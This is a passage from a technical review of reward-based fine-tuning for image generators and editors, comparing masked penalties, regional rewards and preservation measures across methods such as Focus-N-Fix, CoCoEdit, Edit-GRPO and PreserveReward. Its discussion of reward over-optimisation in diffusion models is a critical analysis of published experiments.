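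The method also works only for faults that have a location, such as a six-fingered hand. It can't fix a dull style or some mismatches with the prompt, such as a missing object. If the mask covers the whole picture, the penalty disappears and Focus-N-Fix becomes DRaFT. Xing and colleagues suggest training for overall qualities first and then using Focus-N-Fix to repair local faults, arguing that the second stage would preserve most of what the first achieved. This is plausible, but if the generator lost its backgrounds in the first stage, the constraint would preserve that damage, because the same generator would provide the reference pictures for the second stage.

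### Whether the mask matters

Focus-N-Fix extends DRaFT with a pixel penalty that keeps each new picture close to a reference picture, and a mask that exempts the faulty region from that penalty. Measuring the mask's contribution would require a comparison with a penalty that covers the whole picture. Neither the paper nor its appendix includes that comparison, whether with a KL penalty or with the same pixel penalty and no mask. Xing and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, β, but kept the mask throughout, and at β = 0 the method is simply DRaFT. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of exempting the faulty region from the effect of having any such penalty.

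Constraints that aren't limited to a region also help this kind of training. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* applies DRaFT to generators that need only two or eight denoising steps. Adding an unmasked squared penalty for departing from the reference model's predictions led to "much better generations" than using LoRA alone.

Clark and colleagues had tested three whole-image restraints on DRaFT. They trained on HPSv2 and checked image quality with a separate measure, PickScore. The restraints were a KL penalty calculated only at the last denoising step, stopping training earlier, and scaling down the trained LoRA adapter. Scaling down the adapter worked best.

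Xing and colleagues could have compared Focus-N-Fix with a scaled-down version of DRaFT's adapter, an easy control that needs no further training. They could have reduced the adapter's scale until its images were as close to the originals as those from Focus-N-Fix, then shown both sets to the raters. If the scaled-down adapter had repaired as many faults with as little damage, the mask would have been unnecessary.

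One reason to expect the mask to help is that, without it, the penalty also applies to the repair. If the repair changes 5% of a picture by 0.3, the penalty for it at β = 0.001 is about 0.06. This reduces the incentive to make the repair but wouldn't cancel a gain as large as the stop sign's 0.26.

The effect on the background is less obvious and may be more important. The norm is the square root of a sum of squared changes, so a small change, such as a shift of 0.02 across the other 95% of the picture, adds much less to the norm when there is already a large change elsewhere.

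| Penalty at β = 0.001 | Cost of the repair | Extra cost of the background shift |
|---|---|---|
| With the mask | 0 | 0.017 |
| Without the mask | 0.059 | 0.0025 |

The background shift adds about seven times as much to the penalty with the mask as without it, because the mask keeps the repair out of the sum. A penalty without a mask would discourage the repair somewhat and protect the background from slight drift much less. Raising β would restore the protection but penalise the repair even more. This applies to the unsquared norm that Xing and colleagues used. If the norm were squared, the background shift would add the same amount to the penalty with or without the mask.

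This calculation shows only what the objective rewards, and a real generator may behave differently. A direct test would be to train one generator with the mask and one without it, adjust β until both gain the same reward, and have people judge the results. A third generator could be trained with masks taken from other pictures, so that the penalty covers about as much of each picture but exempts the wrong part. If that generator did as well as the one with the correct masks, the location of the exempt region would not matter.

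## Image editing, where damage outside the target can be measured

In image editing, the user supplies a source picture and an instruction, such as "change the car to red", and everything except the car should stay as it was. A program can therefore measure the damage by comparing the rest of the edited picture with the source. The source is a better reference than the original generator's picture, which Focus-N-Fix had to use, because people may not mind changes to that picture.

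This doesn't work for edits that should alter the whole picture, such as a change of style, so researchers leave them out of the test. Even a local edit may rightly affect its surroundings, for example by removing a shadow, so a little of the measured damage may be legitimate.

### Measuring change outside the edit

A mask first marks the part of the picture that the instruction is about. For the rest, the program works out the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared difference between the colour values before and after the edit. PSNR puts this on a logarithmic scale:

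PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( MAX² / MSE )

MAX is the highest possible colour value. A 10-decibel (dB) fall in PSNR multiplies the squared error by ten, so a fall of 5.15 dB multiplies it by about 3.3 (10^0.515). A fall of that size from 24.2 dB raises the typical difference in a colour value from 6% of the brightness range to 11%.

PSNR depends only on the size of the differences. Brightening a background evenly by 6% gives a PSNR of about 24, and so does adding noise of the same typical size, which most people would find much worse. Researchers therefore report other measures alongside it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two pictures in small windows:

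SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ( (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂) )

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightnesses in the window, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances, σ₁₂ the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ small constants that keep the fraction stable. Identical windows score 1. Uniform brightening changes only the averages, while noise lowers the covariance relative to the variances, so noise lowers SSIM more.

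LPIPS compares how a vision network responds to the two pictures, and lower values mean they look more alike. The unchanged ratio is the share of pixels outside the edit whose three colour values, on a scale of 0 to 255, differ from the source by less than 20 in total. It measures how much of the area changed, but not how large the changes were.

### What Edit-R1 does to the rest of the picture

*UniWorld-V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Edit-R1, which trains image editors on a whole-image reward. The editor makes 12 versions of each requested edit. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, rates each version from 0 to 5 based on the source image, the edited image and the instruction. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Training uses DiffusionNFT with a KL penalty of only 0.0001.

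The rating instructions give a 0 to an edit that changes the wrong object or fails the requirements, and a 5 to one that changes the right object, meets the requirements and looks good. The general template has no criterion for whether the rest of the picture stayed the same, although the extra requirements for each type of edit might include one.

Training with Edit-R1 raised the open editor FLUX.1 Kontext's score from 6.00 to 6.74 on GEdit-Bench, a set of editing requests for which a vision-language model scores the results out of 10. People also preferred the trained editor to the original, both for following instructions and for image quality. Li and colleagues didn't ask them about unwanted changes, but did see edits that strayed from the source picture when using a judge with 3 billion parameters. They called this reward hacking and found that a 7-billion-parameter judge reduced it.

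Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoEdit*, added masks to GEdit-Bench and measured the side effects. In their tests, Edit-R1 raised FLUX.1 Kontext's editing score from 6.29 to 7.11, but PSNR outside the edit fell from 24.2 to 19.0, which is the 5.15 dB fall in the example above. LPIPS, a measure of difference that is closer to human perception, rose from 0.150 to 0.214.

In *Edit-GRPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) made their own masks and also found that Edit-R1 damaged the picture outside the target. Both teams tested two editors, FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, on two benchmarks.

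| Benchmark and editor | PSNR before and after Edit-R1, Wu and colleagues | PSNR before and after Edit-R1, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GEdit-Bench, FLUX.1 Kontext | 24.2, 19.0 | 22.4, 19.5 |
| GEdit-Bench, Qwen-Image-Edit | 19.5, 18.4 | 21.6, 20.5 |
| ImgEdit, FLUX.1 Kontext | 19.6, 15.7 | 22.9, 18.8 |
| ImgEdit, Qwen-Image-Edit | 17.6, 16.1 | 19.7, 17.9 |

PSNR fell in all eight comparisons. In three of the four rows, the two teams' estimates of the fall differ by less than 0.3 dB, which is close, given that they used different masks.

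The absolute figures differ because the teams measured different pixels in different pictures. Wu and colleagues made one mask per request, widened it and corrected mistakes by hand. Xu and colleagues ran automatic segmentation on both the source and the edited picture, and counted everything marked in either as part of the edit. Xu and colleagues also left out requests to change text, which Wu and colleagues kept, and dropped pictures where the edit covered nearly all or almost none of the image.

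Marking the edited picture as well makes sense when a new object is larger than the one it replaces. But it gives each editor its own mask, so an editor that draws an oversized object gets a larger exempt area. This may be why Xu and colleagues found a smaller fall for FLUX.1 Kontext on GEdit-Bench, though neither team tested this explanation.

Wu and colleagues also asked 30 volunteers, most of them computer vision researchers, to rank edits of 100 pictures. The volunteers saw the source and the mask, and had to consider both the edit and any unnecessary changes elsewhere. Among versions of FLUX.1 Kontext, the original had an average rank of 2.1, where 1 is best, and the version trained with Edit-R1 had 2.6. For Qwen-Image-Edit, the ranks were 2.7 and 3.3. In the study by Li and colleagues, people preferred the Edit-R1 version of FLUX.1 Kontext to the original, so the result may depend on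 whether raters are asked about the background. Each team was also promoting its own method, which may help explain the difference.

Such damage also has causes other than reinforcement learning. GPT-Image-1, OpenAI's image model from 2025, had one of the highest editing scores in the tests by Wu and colleagues, but its PSNR outside the edited area was only about 12, which means that pixels there typically differed from the original by a quarter of the brightness range.

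### CoCoEdit

CoCoEdit, Wu and colleagues' method, builds on Edit-R1. It needs a mask for every picture during training, though not once the editor is trained. To build the training set, they took about 500,000 existing examples of local edits, used Qwen2.5-VL and a segmentation program to mark the targets, and widened the masks to leave room for new shapes. They kept the best 8%, about 40,000 examples, judged by how clear the instruction was, how accurate the mask was and how prominent the target was.

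CoCoEdit adds a similarity reward to the judge's rating. To calculate it, CoCoEdit divides the PSNR outside the edit by 40, caps the result at 1, and averages that with SSIM. A picture with a PSNR of 24 and an SSIM of 0.8 gets (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7. For Qwen-Image-Edit, the judge's rating makes up 80% of the total reward and similarity makes up 20%.

The similarity reward is still one number for the whole image. If an edit ruins one corner of the background, the reward falls but contains no information about where the damage is. CoCoEdit therefore also adds terms to the training loss that apply to specific regions of the image.

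DiffusionNFT turns each edit's reward into a weight r between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for the average of the group. It then adds noise to the finished edit x₀ and has the editor estimate the clean picture. With the settings used for Qwen-Image-Edit, the loss is

r · ‖x − x₀‖² + (1 − r) · ‖(2x_old − x) − x₀‖²

where x is the current editor's estimate and x_old is the estimate from the version that made the edits. The expression 2x_old − x is the mirror image of x on the other side of x_old. For a good edit, the first part dominates and pulls x towards it. For a poor one, the second part pulls the mirror image towards the edit, which pushes x away.

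For good edits, CoCoEdit adds a penalty outside the edit region:

r · λ · max(0, distance from x to the source − 0.001)

The distance covers only the area outside the mask, as in Focus-N-Fix, but the reference is the user's own picture. The allowance of 0.001 accounts for the masks' imprecise edges.

For poor edits, which Wu and colleagues say often change too little, CoCoEdit adds a term inside the edit region:

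(1 − r) · λ · max(0, τ − distance from 2x_old − x to the source)

The threshold τ is the distance between the sampled edit and the source in the same region, so it adapts to the kind of edit. The term is meant to push the editor to change more.

With CoCoEdit, FLUX.1 Kontext reached a PSNR of 25.3, higher than the original editor's 24.2, so CoCoEdit also reduced damage that was there before reinforcement learning. Its editing score was 6.94, a little below the 7.11 it reached with Edit-R1. Qwen-Image-Edit had an editing score of 7.75 with both methods, but its PSNR was 22.3 with CoCoEdit and 18.4 with Edit-R1. At least for that editor, the extra damage wasn't necessary to reach that score.

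PSNR and SSIM are part of CoCoEdit's reward, so a rise in either is weak evidence on its own. LPIPS, which isn't part of the reward, also improved, from 0.150 for the original FLUX.1 Kontext to 0.139. The volunteers ranked CoCoEdit's edits best for both editors, with average ranks of 1.6 and 1.4.

The constraint may hurt edits that should change the whole picture. On requests for a new style, Edit-R1 raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score from 5.69 to 6.55, while CoCoEdit raised it only to 5.76. But CoCoEdit trained only on local edits, so the constraint may not be the reason for the gap, and the gap did not appear with Qwen-Image-Edit. Neither PSNR nor the penalty applies inside the edit region, where CoCoEdit can also lose detail, such as the folds in a recoloured dress.

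Wu and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen-Image-Edit without some of the parts:

| Training | Editing score on GEdit-Bench | PSNR outside the edit |
|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 7.56 | 19.5 |
| Judge's rating only | 7.74 | 18.2 |
| Rating and similarity reward | 7.73 | 20.2 |
| Rating, similarity reward and outside penalty | 7.69 | 22.6 |
| All parts | 7.75 | 22.3 |
| All parts except the similarity reward | 7.73 | 21.1 |

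All these runs used the same 40,000 examples, so better data can't explain the improvement. The similarity reward alone undid the damage from the judge's rating. The penalty outside the edit added another 2.5 dB, probably because it acts directly on the places that changed.

It is less clear that the term for poor edits works as intended. Suppose the source has the value 0 at some point in the edit region, the old editor's estimate is 1 and the current editor's is 1.1. Reflecting the current estimate around the old one gives a mirror image of 0.9. Pushing the mirror image away from the source, up to 1, lowers the current estimate to 1, so the editor changes the source less. The term has the intended effect mainly where the old editor changed almost nothing. The editing score did rise from 7.69 to 7.75 when Wu and colleagues added the term, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

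### A separate advantage for each region

Edit-GRPO keeps editing and preservation separate throughout training. Xu and colleagues give each image two advantages, one for the region to be edited and one for the region to be preserved, whereas ordinary GRPO applies a single advantage to the whole image.

1. The editor makes eight versions of an edit. A language model works out from the instruction what should change, and the segmentation program marks it in the source and in each version.
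2. Each version gets an editing reward, which combines a vision-language model's rating with a CLIP score for whether the picture changed in the direction the instruction describes.
3. It also gets a preservation reward for the area outside the mask, based on the average colour difference, SSIM and LPIPS.
4. GRPO's usual formula turns each reward into an advantage of its own.
5. The editing advantage changes the probability of the denoising steps only inside the mask, and the preservation advantage only outside it.

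Suppose one version has the best edit in its group but the worst background, with an editing advantage of 1.2 and a preservation advantage of −1.2. If training added the two, they would cancel out and the editor would learn nothing from this version. If training instead applies each advantage to its own region, it makes the edit more likely and the background damage less likely.

The method also averages the log-probabilities within each region, so an edit's weight doesn't depend on its size. In an average over the whole picture, an edit that covers 5% of the area would get only 5% of the weight.

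To test the separation, Xu and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Kontext in four ways:

| Training | Unchanged ratio | PSNR outside the edit | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 57.6% | 22.4 | 6.04 |
| Editing reward only | 52.5% | 21.2 | 6.44 |
| Preservation reward only | 64.1% | 24.5 | 5.09 |
| Both rewards, added together | 57.9% | 22.8 | 6.15 |
| Both rewards, each in its own region | 60.3% | 22.9 | 6.34 |

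Applying each reward only in its own region gave better results on all three measures than adding the rewards together. PSNR rose by only 0.1 dB, the unchanged ratio by 2.4 percentage points and the editing score by 0.19. Both versions used masks to calculate the preservation reward, so the comparison tests whether applying the rewards by region also helps.

However, it tests this at only one setting. Adding the rewards with different weights might have produced an equally good compromise, and checking this would require trying several weights for both versions. Xu and colleagues also didn't use human raters, and their preservation reward includes or closely resembles every preservation measure they report.

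With FLUX.1 Kontext, Edit-GRPO has an editing score of 6.34, well below the 6.84 that the same team measured for Edit-R1. With Qwen-Image-Edit, Edit-GRPO scores slightly higher than Edit-R1, at 7.83 compared with 7.77. CoCoEdit shows the same pattern, so protecting the background seems to lower the editing score less when the editor is already good at following instructions.

Training a model to make better edits can still change the background, because the same weights generate both the edited region and the background. Xu and colleagues say the conflict between improving the edit and preserving the background is smaller but remains.

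Edit-R1, CoCoEdit and Edit-GRPO all used the same weak KL penalty of 0.0001, so their results don't show whether a stronger whole-image penalty would have prevented Edit-R1's damage. The Focus-N-Fix trial also lacked this comparison.

### When the editor stops editing

An unchanged picture gets a perfect preservation score, so if the reward weights preservation too heavily, the easiest way for an editing model to raise its reward is to do less of what the user asked.

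Wu and colleagues saw this when they gave the judge's rating and the similarity reward equal weight. PSNR rose quickly, the editing score collapsed, and the editor eventually returned pictures with no visible edit. They explain that the similarity reward is more sensitive to small changes than the judge is.

Suppose a full edit gets 0.90 from the judge and 0.60 for similarity, while a timid one gets 0.75 and 0.80.

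| Weights (judge and similarity) | Full edit | Timid edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.840 | 0.760 |

With equal weights, training favours conservative edits, so the model edits more conservatively in the next round. In the actual runs, training was stable when similarity had 10% to 30% of the weight. With no weight on similarity, the editing score rose steadily while PSNR kept falling.

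In the Edit-GRPO tests, training on preservation alone lowered the overall editing score from 6.04 to 5.09. The instruction-following score fell from 6.58 to 5.42, but the image quality score rose from 7.43 to 7.76, the highest of any version. Source pictures usually look fine before editing, so a model can raise its image quality score by changing less of the picture.

Editors that receive the mask along with the request can also fail to edit. In tests by Wu and colleagues, FLUX.1-Fill, which redraws only the masked area, had a PSNR of 26.8, higher than any version of FLUX.1 Kontext, but its editing score was 3.26.

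### When a close copy is a worse picture

An edit can also stay close to the source image and still spoil it. *Training-Free Reward-Guided Image Editing via Trajectory Optimal Control* (Chang, Kim and Ye, 2025) studied ways to raise an image's reward without training the generator. The simplest, gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the score. It left the source mostly unchanged but added severe artefacts.

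Their own method also follows the reward's gradient, but makes its changes through the generator. It first finds a sequence of denoising steps that ends at the source picture. It then adds a small adjustment u to each step and looks for the adjustments that minimise

½ ∫ ‖u‖² dt − r(x)

where r(x) is the reward for the finished picture and the integral adds up the squared adjustments over time. To do this, it carries the reward's gradient back through the steps, updates the adjustments and generates the picture again. It repeats this until the result settles. The cost of the adjustments keeps the process close to what the generator would normally do.

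Chang and colleagues tested these methods on 300 pictures with ImageReward as the target. In a separate study covering several kinds of edit, 42 people rated 50 pictures on a five-point scale. The table also includes DPS, which turns the source picture into noise and then regenerates it with reward guidance.

| Method | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Aesthetics | LPIPS from the source | Faithfulness, rated by people | Quality, rated by people |
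|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source picture) | 0.15 | 0.239 | 6.05 | 0 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.91 | 0.225 | 5.58 | 0.147 | 3.37 | 2.53 |
| DPS | 1.60 | 0.232 | 5.83 | 0.288 | 3.15 | 3.12 |
| Trajectory control | 1.89 | 0.253 | 6.11 | 0.172 | 3.60 | 3.36 |

Gradient ascent had the highest ImageReward score and stayed closest to the source by LPIPS, but its HPSv2 and aesthetics scores were lower than the source picture's. People rated its pictures more faithful than those from DPS but of clearly lower quality. These tests didn't use masks, because the reward applied to the whole picture. The same loss of quality could still happen outside a mask, since a faint pattern of artefacts adds little to a pixel penalty.

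Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, write down an objective that includes both kinds of restraint. For a source picture s, it looks for the distribution p of edited pictures that minimises

KL(p ‖ p₀) + a · E[D(s, x)] − b · E[r(x)]

where p₀ is the generator's own distribution, D is half the squared distance from the source, and a and b are weights. The best distribution is proportional to

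p₀(x) · e^(b·r(x) − a·D(s, x))

This is the earlier formula for the best distribution under a KL penalty, with an extra factor containing D that favours pictures close to the source. The term with p₀ favours plausible pictures. Gradient ascent on pixels has neither term and stays near the source only because it stops after a limited number of steps.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues left out the p₀ term but kept the penalty for distance from the source. With the largest reward weight, ImageReward was hardly higher than with moderate weights, but HPSv2, the aesthetics score and a CLIP score all got worse as optimisation went on. This penalty didn't prevent over-optimisation, although the test used only three pictures.

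Much of the trouble with gradient ascent may come from changing pixels directly. Zhou and colleagues applied it instead to the latent of Stable Diffusion 3, which the decoder then turned into an image. Gradient ascent scored 0.261 on HPSv2 in this setting, while their own method and trajectory control both scored 0.262. A decoder trained on real images probably can't reproduce many of the pixel patterns that exploit a reward model.

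The decoder can't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. When Zhou and colleagues used a CLIP score to add sunglasses to a face, the score rose from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. They then added a term based on the difference between the generator's predictions for a description of the source image and for a description of the requested one. The sunglasses appeared, but the CLIP score was only 0.271.

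## Rewards given region by region, and the weaknesses of masks

A regional constraint penalises changes outside a mask by comparing the picture with a reference, without judging its quality. A regional reward needs no reference picture, but it requires a quality judgement for each region, and each region's score affects only that region. It protects the background only if the background has its own score. Edit-GRPO gives one reward to the edit and another to everything else, and other methods divide the picture further.

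### A score for every edited region

*SpatialFlow-GRPO* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) deals with requests that contain several edits. One example is a request for a red skirt, a small dog, a letter V on the wall and an empty doorway. If the skirt is right but the dog is missing, Flow-GRPO gives the whole picture one advantage, so training reinforces or discourages both regions together.

SpatialFlow-GRPO uses a reward model called SFReward, which draws a box around each edited region, labels it and scores it. To train SFReward, the researchers collected 14,276 edited pictures, had experts mark the regions, and had Gemini 3 Pro supply the scores. Each region gets two marks out of 25, one for carrying out the edit and one for not changing more than necessary. The background gets a single mark for how well the editor preserved it. A region's reward is

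R = √( lowest mark for the region × lowest mark for image quality ) / constant

In one example, the user wants a red shirt and a new tree. The lowest marks are 20 for the shirt, 15 for the tree, 21 for the background and 20 for image quality. Leaving out the constant, the rewards are 20.0 for the shirt, 17.3 for the tree and 20.5 for the background. The whole-image version would be 19.0 everywhere. But the image quality mark always covers the whole picture, so an artefact in the sky also lowers the reward for the shirt.

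The editor makes 12 versions of each edit. Training compares the tree in one version only with the trees in the others, using GRPO's usual formula, so an easy edit doesn't compete with a hard one. It then mixes the result with the whole-image advantage:

(1 − α) · A(whole image) + α · A(region)

The mixing weight α rises from 0 to 0.5 over the first 500 of 2,000 training steps. Each mixed advantage applies only to its own region's positions in the latent, and positions outside all the boxes get the background's advantage. A region's weight in the loss is proportional to its area raised to the power 0.7, so an edit that covers 5% of the picture gets about 11% of the weight.

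Yang, Long and colleagues compared this with Flow-GRPO, using SFReward and the same training data for both. They tested on GEdit-Bench and on MultiEditBench, their own set of 500 requests with two to five edits each.

| Editor | Training | GEdit-Bench | MultiEditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGen2 | None | 6.42 | 6.41 |
| OmniGen2 | Flow-GRPO | 6.99 | 7.52 |
| OmniGen2 | SpatialFlow-GRPO | 7.29 | 8.11 |
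| FLUX.2-klein | None | 6.58 | 7.85 |
| FLUX.2-klein | Flow-GRPO | 6.73 | 7.97 |
| FLUX.2-klein | SpatialFlow-GRPO | 6.80 | 8.04 |

With regional scores alone (α fixed at 1), OmniGen2 gained 0.50 on GEdit-Bench, compared with 0.57 with Flow-GRPO. Weighting the regional and whole-image advantages equally raised the gain to 0.62. The researchers explain that purely local scores can weaken composition and naturalness, and can amplify noise. GRPO already turns tiny differences in score into large advantages, and with regional scores it can do so separately in every region.

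The lead of 0.30 over Flow-GRPO is probably an overestimate, because it comes from the best of 14 settings, all compared on GEdit-Bench itself. In the 12 settings that mix regional and whole-image advantages, the median gain was 0.66, only 0.09 more than Flow-GRPO's. Changing the power from 0.7 to 0.5 or 0.9 cut the gain from 0.87 to 0.68 or 0.67. A peak this narrow suggests that luck contributed to the best result, although 11 of the 12 mixed settings beat Flow-GRPO.

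These tests also don't measure the background separately, so they can't show how much the background's own reward protected it. SFReward may be a weak measure of how well the background is preserved. When people chose which of two edits was more consistent with the source, its scores matched their choice 62% of the time, compared with 72% for EditScore.

### A credit map from the reward's gradient

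SGA-Flow-GRPO, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, divides the credit for text-to-image training without boxes or masks. They object that a hard mask makes the credit change abruptly at its edge, and that a misplaced edge gives credit to the wrong patches. A mask that sets the background's credit to zero also removes a signal that helps maintain the quality of the whole picture.

Their alternative starts from G, the size of the reward's gradient at each position, and converts it into a credit S between 0 and 1:

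S = 1 / (1 + e^(z/τ)), where z = (G − median) / MAD

The median is over the whole picture, and MAD (median absolute deviation) is the typical distance of G from that median. Training multiplies the picture's advantage by S at each position, so positions with large gradients get little credit.

In practice this map is close to a hard mask. At the best setting, τ = 0.1, a position one MAD above the median gets a credit below 0.0001, and a position one MAD below gets more than 0.9999. By definition, half of all positions are at least that far from the median. Half of the positions also always get a credit below 0.5, even in a portrait where the face fills the frame. Reducing the map to the generator's patches may soften it somewhat.

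Yang, Zhang and colleagues gave low credit to areas with large gradients because they often found such gradients in regions irrelevant to the prompt. The regions where a score is most sensitive to change may not be the ones that contributed most to it. Slight changes to a clearly drawn dog leave it recognisable and may barely affect the score, while a faint pattern added to an empty sky might raise it a lot. Focus-N-Fix uses gradients the opposite way in its safety masks, marking the most sensitive pixels for repair. Either approach may suit a particular reward, but the gradient alone isn't enough to determine which is right.

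Low credit doesn't protect the background, but leaves it mostly unsupervised. Suppose a picture has an advantage of 1.2 and its sky has a credit of 0.01. Training then reinforces the sky with a strength of only 0.012, so a dull sky that accompanies a good subject hardly spreads. But training also barely discourages a ruined sky in a picture with an advantage of −1.2. Updates aimed at the subject also change the model weights used to draw the sky. Only the ordinary KL penalty still restrains the sky, and its weight is 0.004, a tenth of what Liu and colleagues used for the same task.

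The method learns quickly. With it, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.95 on GenEval after 1,800 steps, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.92 after 4,800 in the same comparison. Most of the extra speed came from calculating probabilities patch by patch, while the credit map mainly raised the final score. It isn't obvious why the map helped, because the GenEval score has no gradient, so the map came from PickScore and ImageReward instead. It therefore shows where those two scores are insensitive, which may have little to do with where the object detector found the requested objects.

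Yang, Zhang and colleagues give little evidence on image quality. Apart from GenEval, they report some sample pictures and PickScore results on another set of prompts, and PickScore is one of the scores used to make the map. They give no separate quality scores for the generator trained on GenEval. Those scores matter because Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty did equally well on GenEval while its image quality fell sharply.

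### Weighting one score or scoring each region

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* that a credit map can't reward one part of a picture and penalise another. The credit is never negative, so every region's advantage has the same sign as the whole picture's. If a poster has a perfect title and a garbled subtitle, training either reinforces both or discourages both, though to different degrees. In a test in *CAST* (2026), weighting a whole-image reward by an attention map raised one score from 84.5 to just 84.9.

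Hu and colleagues score each piece of text in a picture separately. Their reward model, TextDART, finds the text, transcribes it and marks malformed letters. Each piece gets a reward for correct wording and well-formed letters, and training compares that reward with those for the same piece in other pictures made from the same prompt. A title can therefore have a positive advantage while the subtitle in the same picture has a negative one. Early denoising steps rely mainly on a whole-image advantage because the position of the text isn't settled yet. Later steps rely mainly on the regional advantages.

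The background gets no regional reward. Hu and colleagues note that rewards for text don't directly constrain the background, so they apply a stronger KL penalty there than in the text. But a KL penalty doesn't preserve a particular background. They report improvements in text accuracy and letter shapes, which are weak evidence about the background.

### Where masks go wrong

Boxes are easy to draw but fit badly. Even a perfectly placed box around a round object is 21% background, so the object's reward also applies to that background. More detailed masks can also cover the wrong area, as Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) describe in *GuardPaint*. This system checks half-finished pictures for nudity and violence and repaints the unsafe part. Its map of unsafe content has only 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers about 73 × 73 pixels of a 512 × 512 picture. The system then marks the 15% of the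 picture with the highest values, however large the unsafe part is.

Dhoot and colleagues warn that in unfamiliar styles and crowded scenes, the mask may cover harmless surroundings or miss the unsafe part. The repair may then be in the wrong place or leave a visible seam. GuardPaint blurs the mask's edge to reduce seams. Training can also cause seams, because a model that learns only from the area inside the mask isn't trained to match that area to what lies outside it.

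Masks also can't help with faults that have no location, such as a dull style or a missing object. Hu and colleagues partly solve this for missing text by looking at where the words appear in other pictures made from the same prompt. This fails if none of those pictures contains the words, and it may give the wrong place if their layouts differ.

A pixel penalty like CoCoEdit's also penalises proper changes to shadows and reflections outside the mask. *RewardFlow* (Susladkar, Jang and colleagues, 2026) steers a generator towards several rewards while it makes a picture, without training it. One reward measures how well the masked object matches a phrase from the request, and subtracts a small "leakage" penalty if the area outside the mask matches the phrase too. For a request to turn a goat yellow, yellow patches on the grass could incur the penalty, but the goat's shadow probably wouldn't.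 The penalty probably wouldn't catch a blurred fence behind the goat either.

The leakage penalty therefore allows some legitimate changes but misses most kinds of damage. For removals, RewardFlow reverses the sign of the whole object reward. As the formula is written, this turns the penalty into a small bonus for content elsewhere that resembles the removed object, although RewardFlow gives the object reward less weight for removals.

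RewardFlow also has a term that pulls the latent towards the source image's latent, and removing it lowered PSNR from 32.1 to 30.0. Adding the object reward, including its leakage penalty, to three whole-image rewards raised PSNR from 28.8 to 29.4. Susladkar and colleagues didn't test the leakage penalty separately, so its share of that gain is unknown.

### Exploits inside the mask

A regional constraint has no effect inside the mask, so a generator can exploit the reward there. GuardPaint's training runs show how this can happen in a model that repaints unsafe areas. The training objective favours reconstructing the masked area better than a frozen copy of the model does if the picture is safe, and worse if it is unsafe. For an unsafe picture, anything unlike the original therefore counts as success, even if it is meaningless.

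Dhoot and colleagues note that the model could score well by suppressing everything inside the mask, so they cap the reward for unsafe pictures. They describe this exploit as a possibility, but they did observe similar ones. Under an earlier training objective, the model filled the mask with plain blue, and the rest of the picture also deteriorated. After they added penalties to keep the model close to a frozen copy of itself and to preserve the area outside the mask, the model smudged hands and feet inside the mask.

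They then replaced the penalty for moving away from the frozen copy with

max(0, d − 0.02)²

where d is the squared difference between the two models' estimates of the finished latent. A difference of 0.05 costs 0.0009 and a difference of 0.10 costs 0.0064, so doubling the difference makes it about seven times as expensive. Small differences cost nothing, which leaves the model free to paint clothing. By the researchers' own estimate, smudging produces differences of 0.01 to 0.03, so the lightest smudging is free as well.

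In the final run, the model first trained on about 2,000 examples of safe replacements. It still smudged pictures at around step 1,000, but later learned to cover the unsafe area with clothing. A run without these examples never stopped smudging. This suggests that the model needed examples of a good repair as well as the penalty.

Focus-N-Fix has a similar weakness. If an artefact score is as high for a blank sign as for a correct one, the generator can erase the lettering inside the mask without penalty. A regional constraint can keep this kind of over-optimisation out of the background, but the results inside the mask still depend on the quality of the reward.

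### Who judges preservation

Pixel measures can't distinguish a proper shadow from an unwanted stain, but a learned judge might, since it can take the instruction into account. *PreserveReward* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model for this purpose. The model receives the instruction and the pictures before and after the edit, explains what has changed, and scores preservation from 0 to 25.

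Small changes are easy to miss in a full-size picture, so two copies of the model act as teachers during training. One receives only matching close-ups from the two pictures. The other also receives the full pictures, which help it judge whether a change follows from the instruction. The model being trained receives only the full pictures and learns to imitate whichever teacher is more useful for each batch. It also learns from reference scores.

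The teachers can be wrong about the score even with the close-ups. Li and colleagues therefore adjust each teacher's probabilities q(s) for the possible scores s to

q*(s) ∝ q(s) · e^(−λ · error(s))

where the error is the squared distance from the reference score. This has the same form as the best distribution under a KL penalty. It keeps the teacher's opinion as far as possible while limiting its average error.

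The 27-billion-parameter version matched human judgements about preservation on 85%, 85% and 81% of pairs in three sets, up from 60%, 58% and 70% for the model it started from. The 9-billion-parameter version reached 81% on the first set, compared with 67% when trained on the reference scores alone.

Li and colleagues then trained the editor Qwen-Image-2.1 with different judges as rewards, and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate how well it avoided unintended changes. On GEdit-Bench, training with four of the five rival judges lowered the editor's score from 8.86 to between 8.47 and 8.75, while training with PreserveReward raised it to 8.99. On another benchmark, KRIS-Bench, PreserveReward raised a consistency score from 3.67 to 4.07 out of 5.

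These results don't include a score for whether the edits succeeded, so part of the gain could have come from edits that changed less, as in some of CoCoEdit's training runs. The evaluator, GPT-6.1 Sol, is also imperfect. Its judgments matched people's on 83%, 80% and 78% of the same pairs, slightly less often than those of the larger version of PreserveReward.

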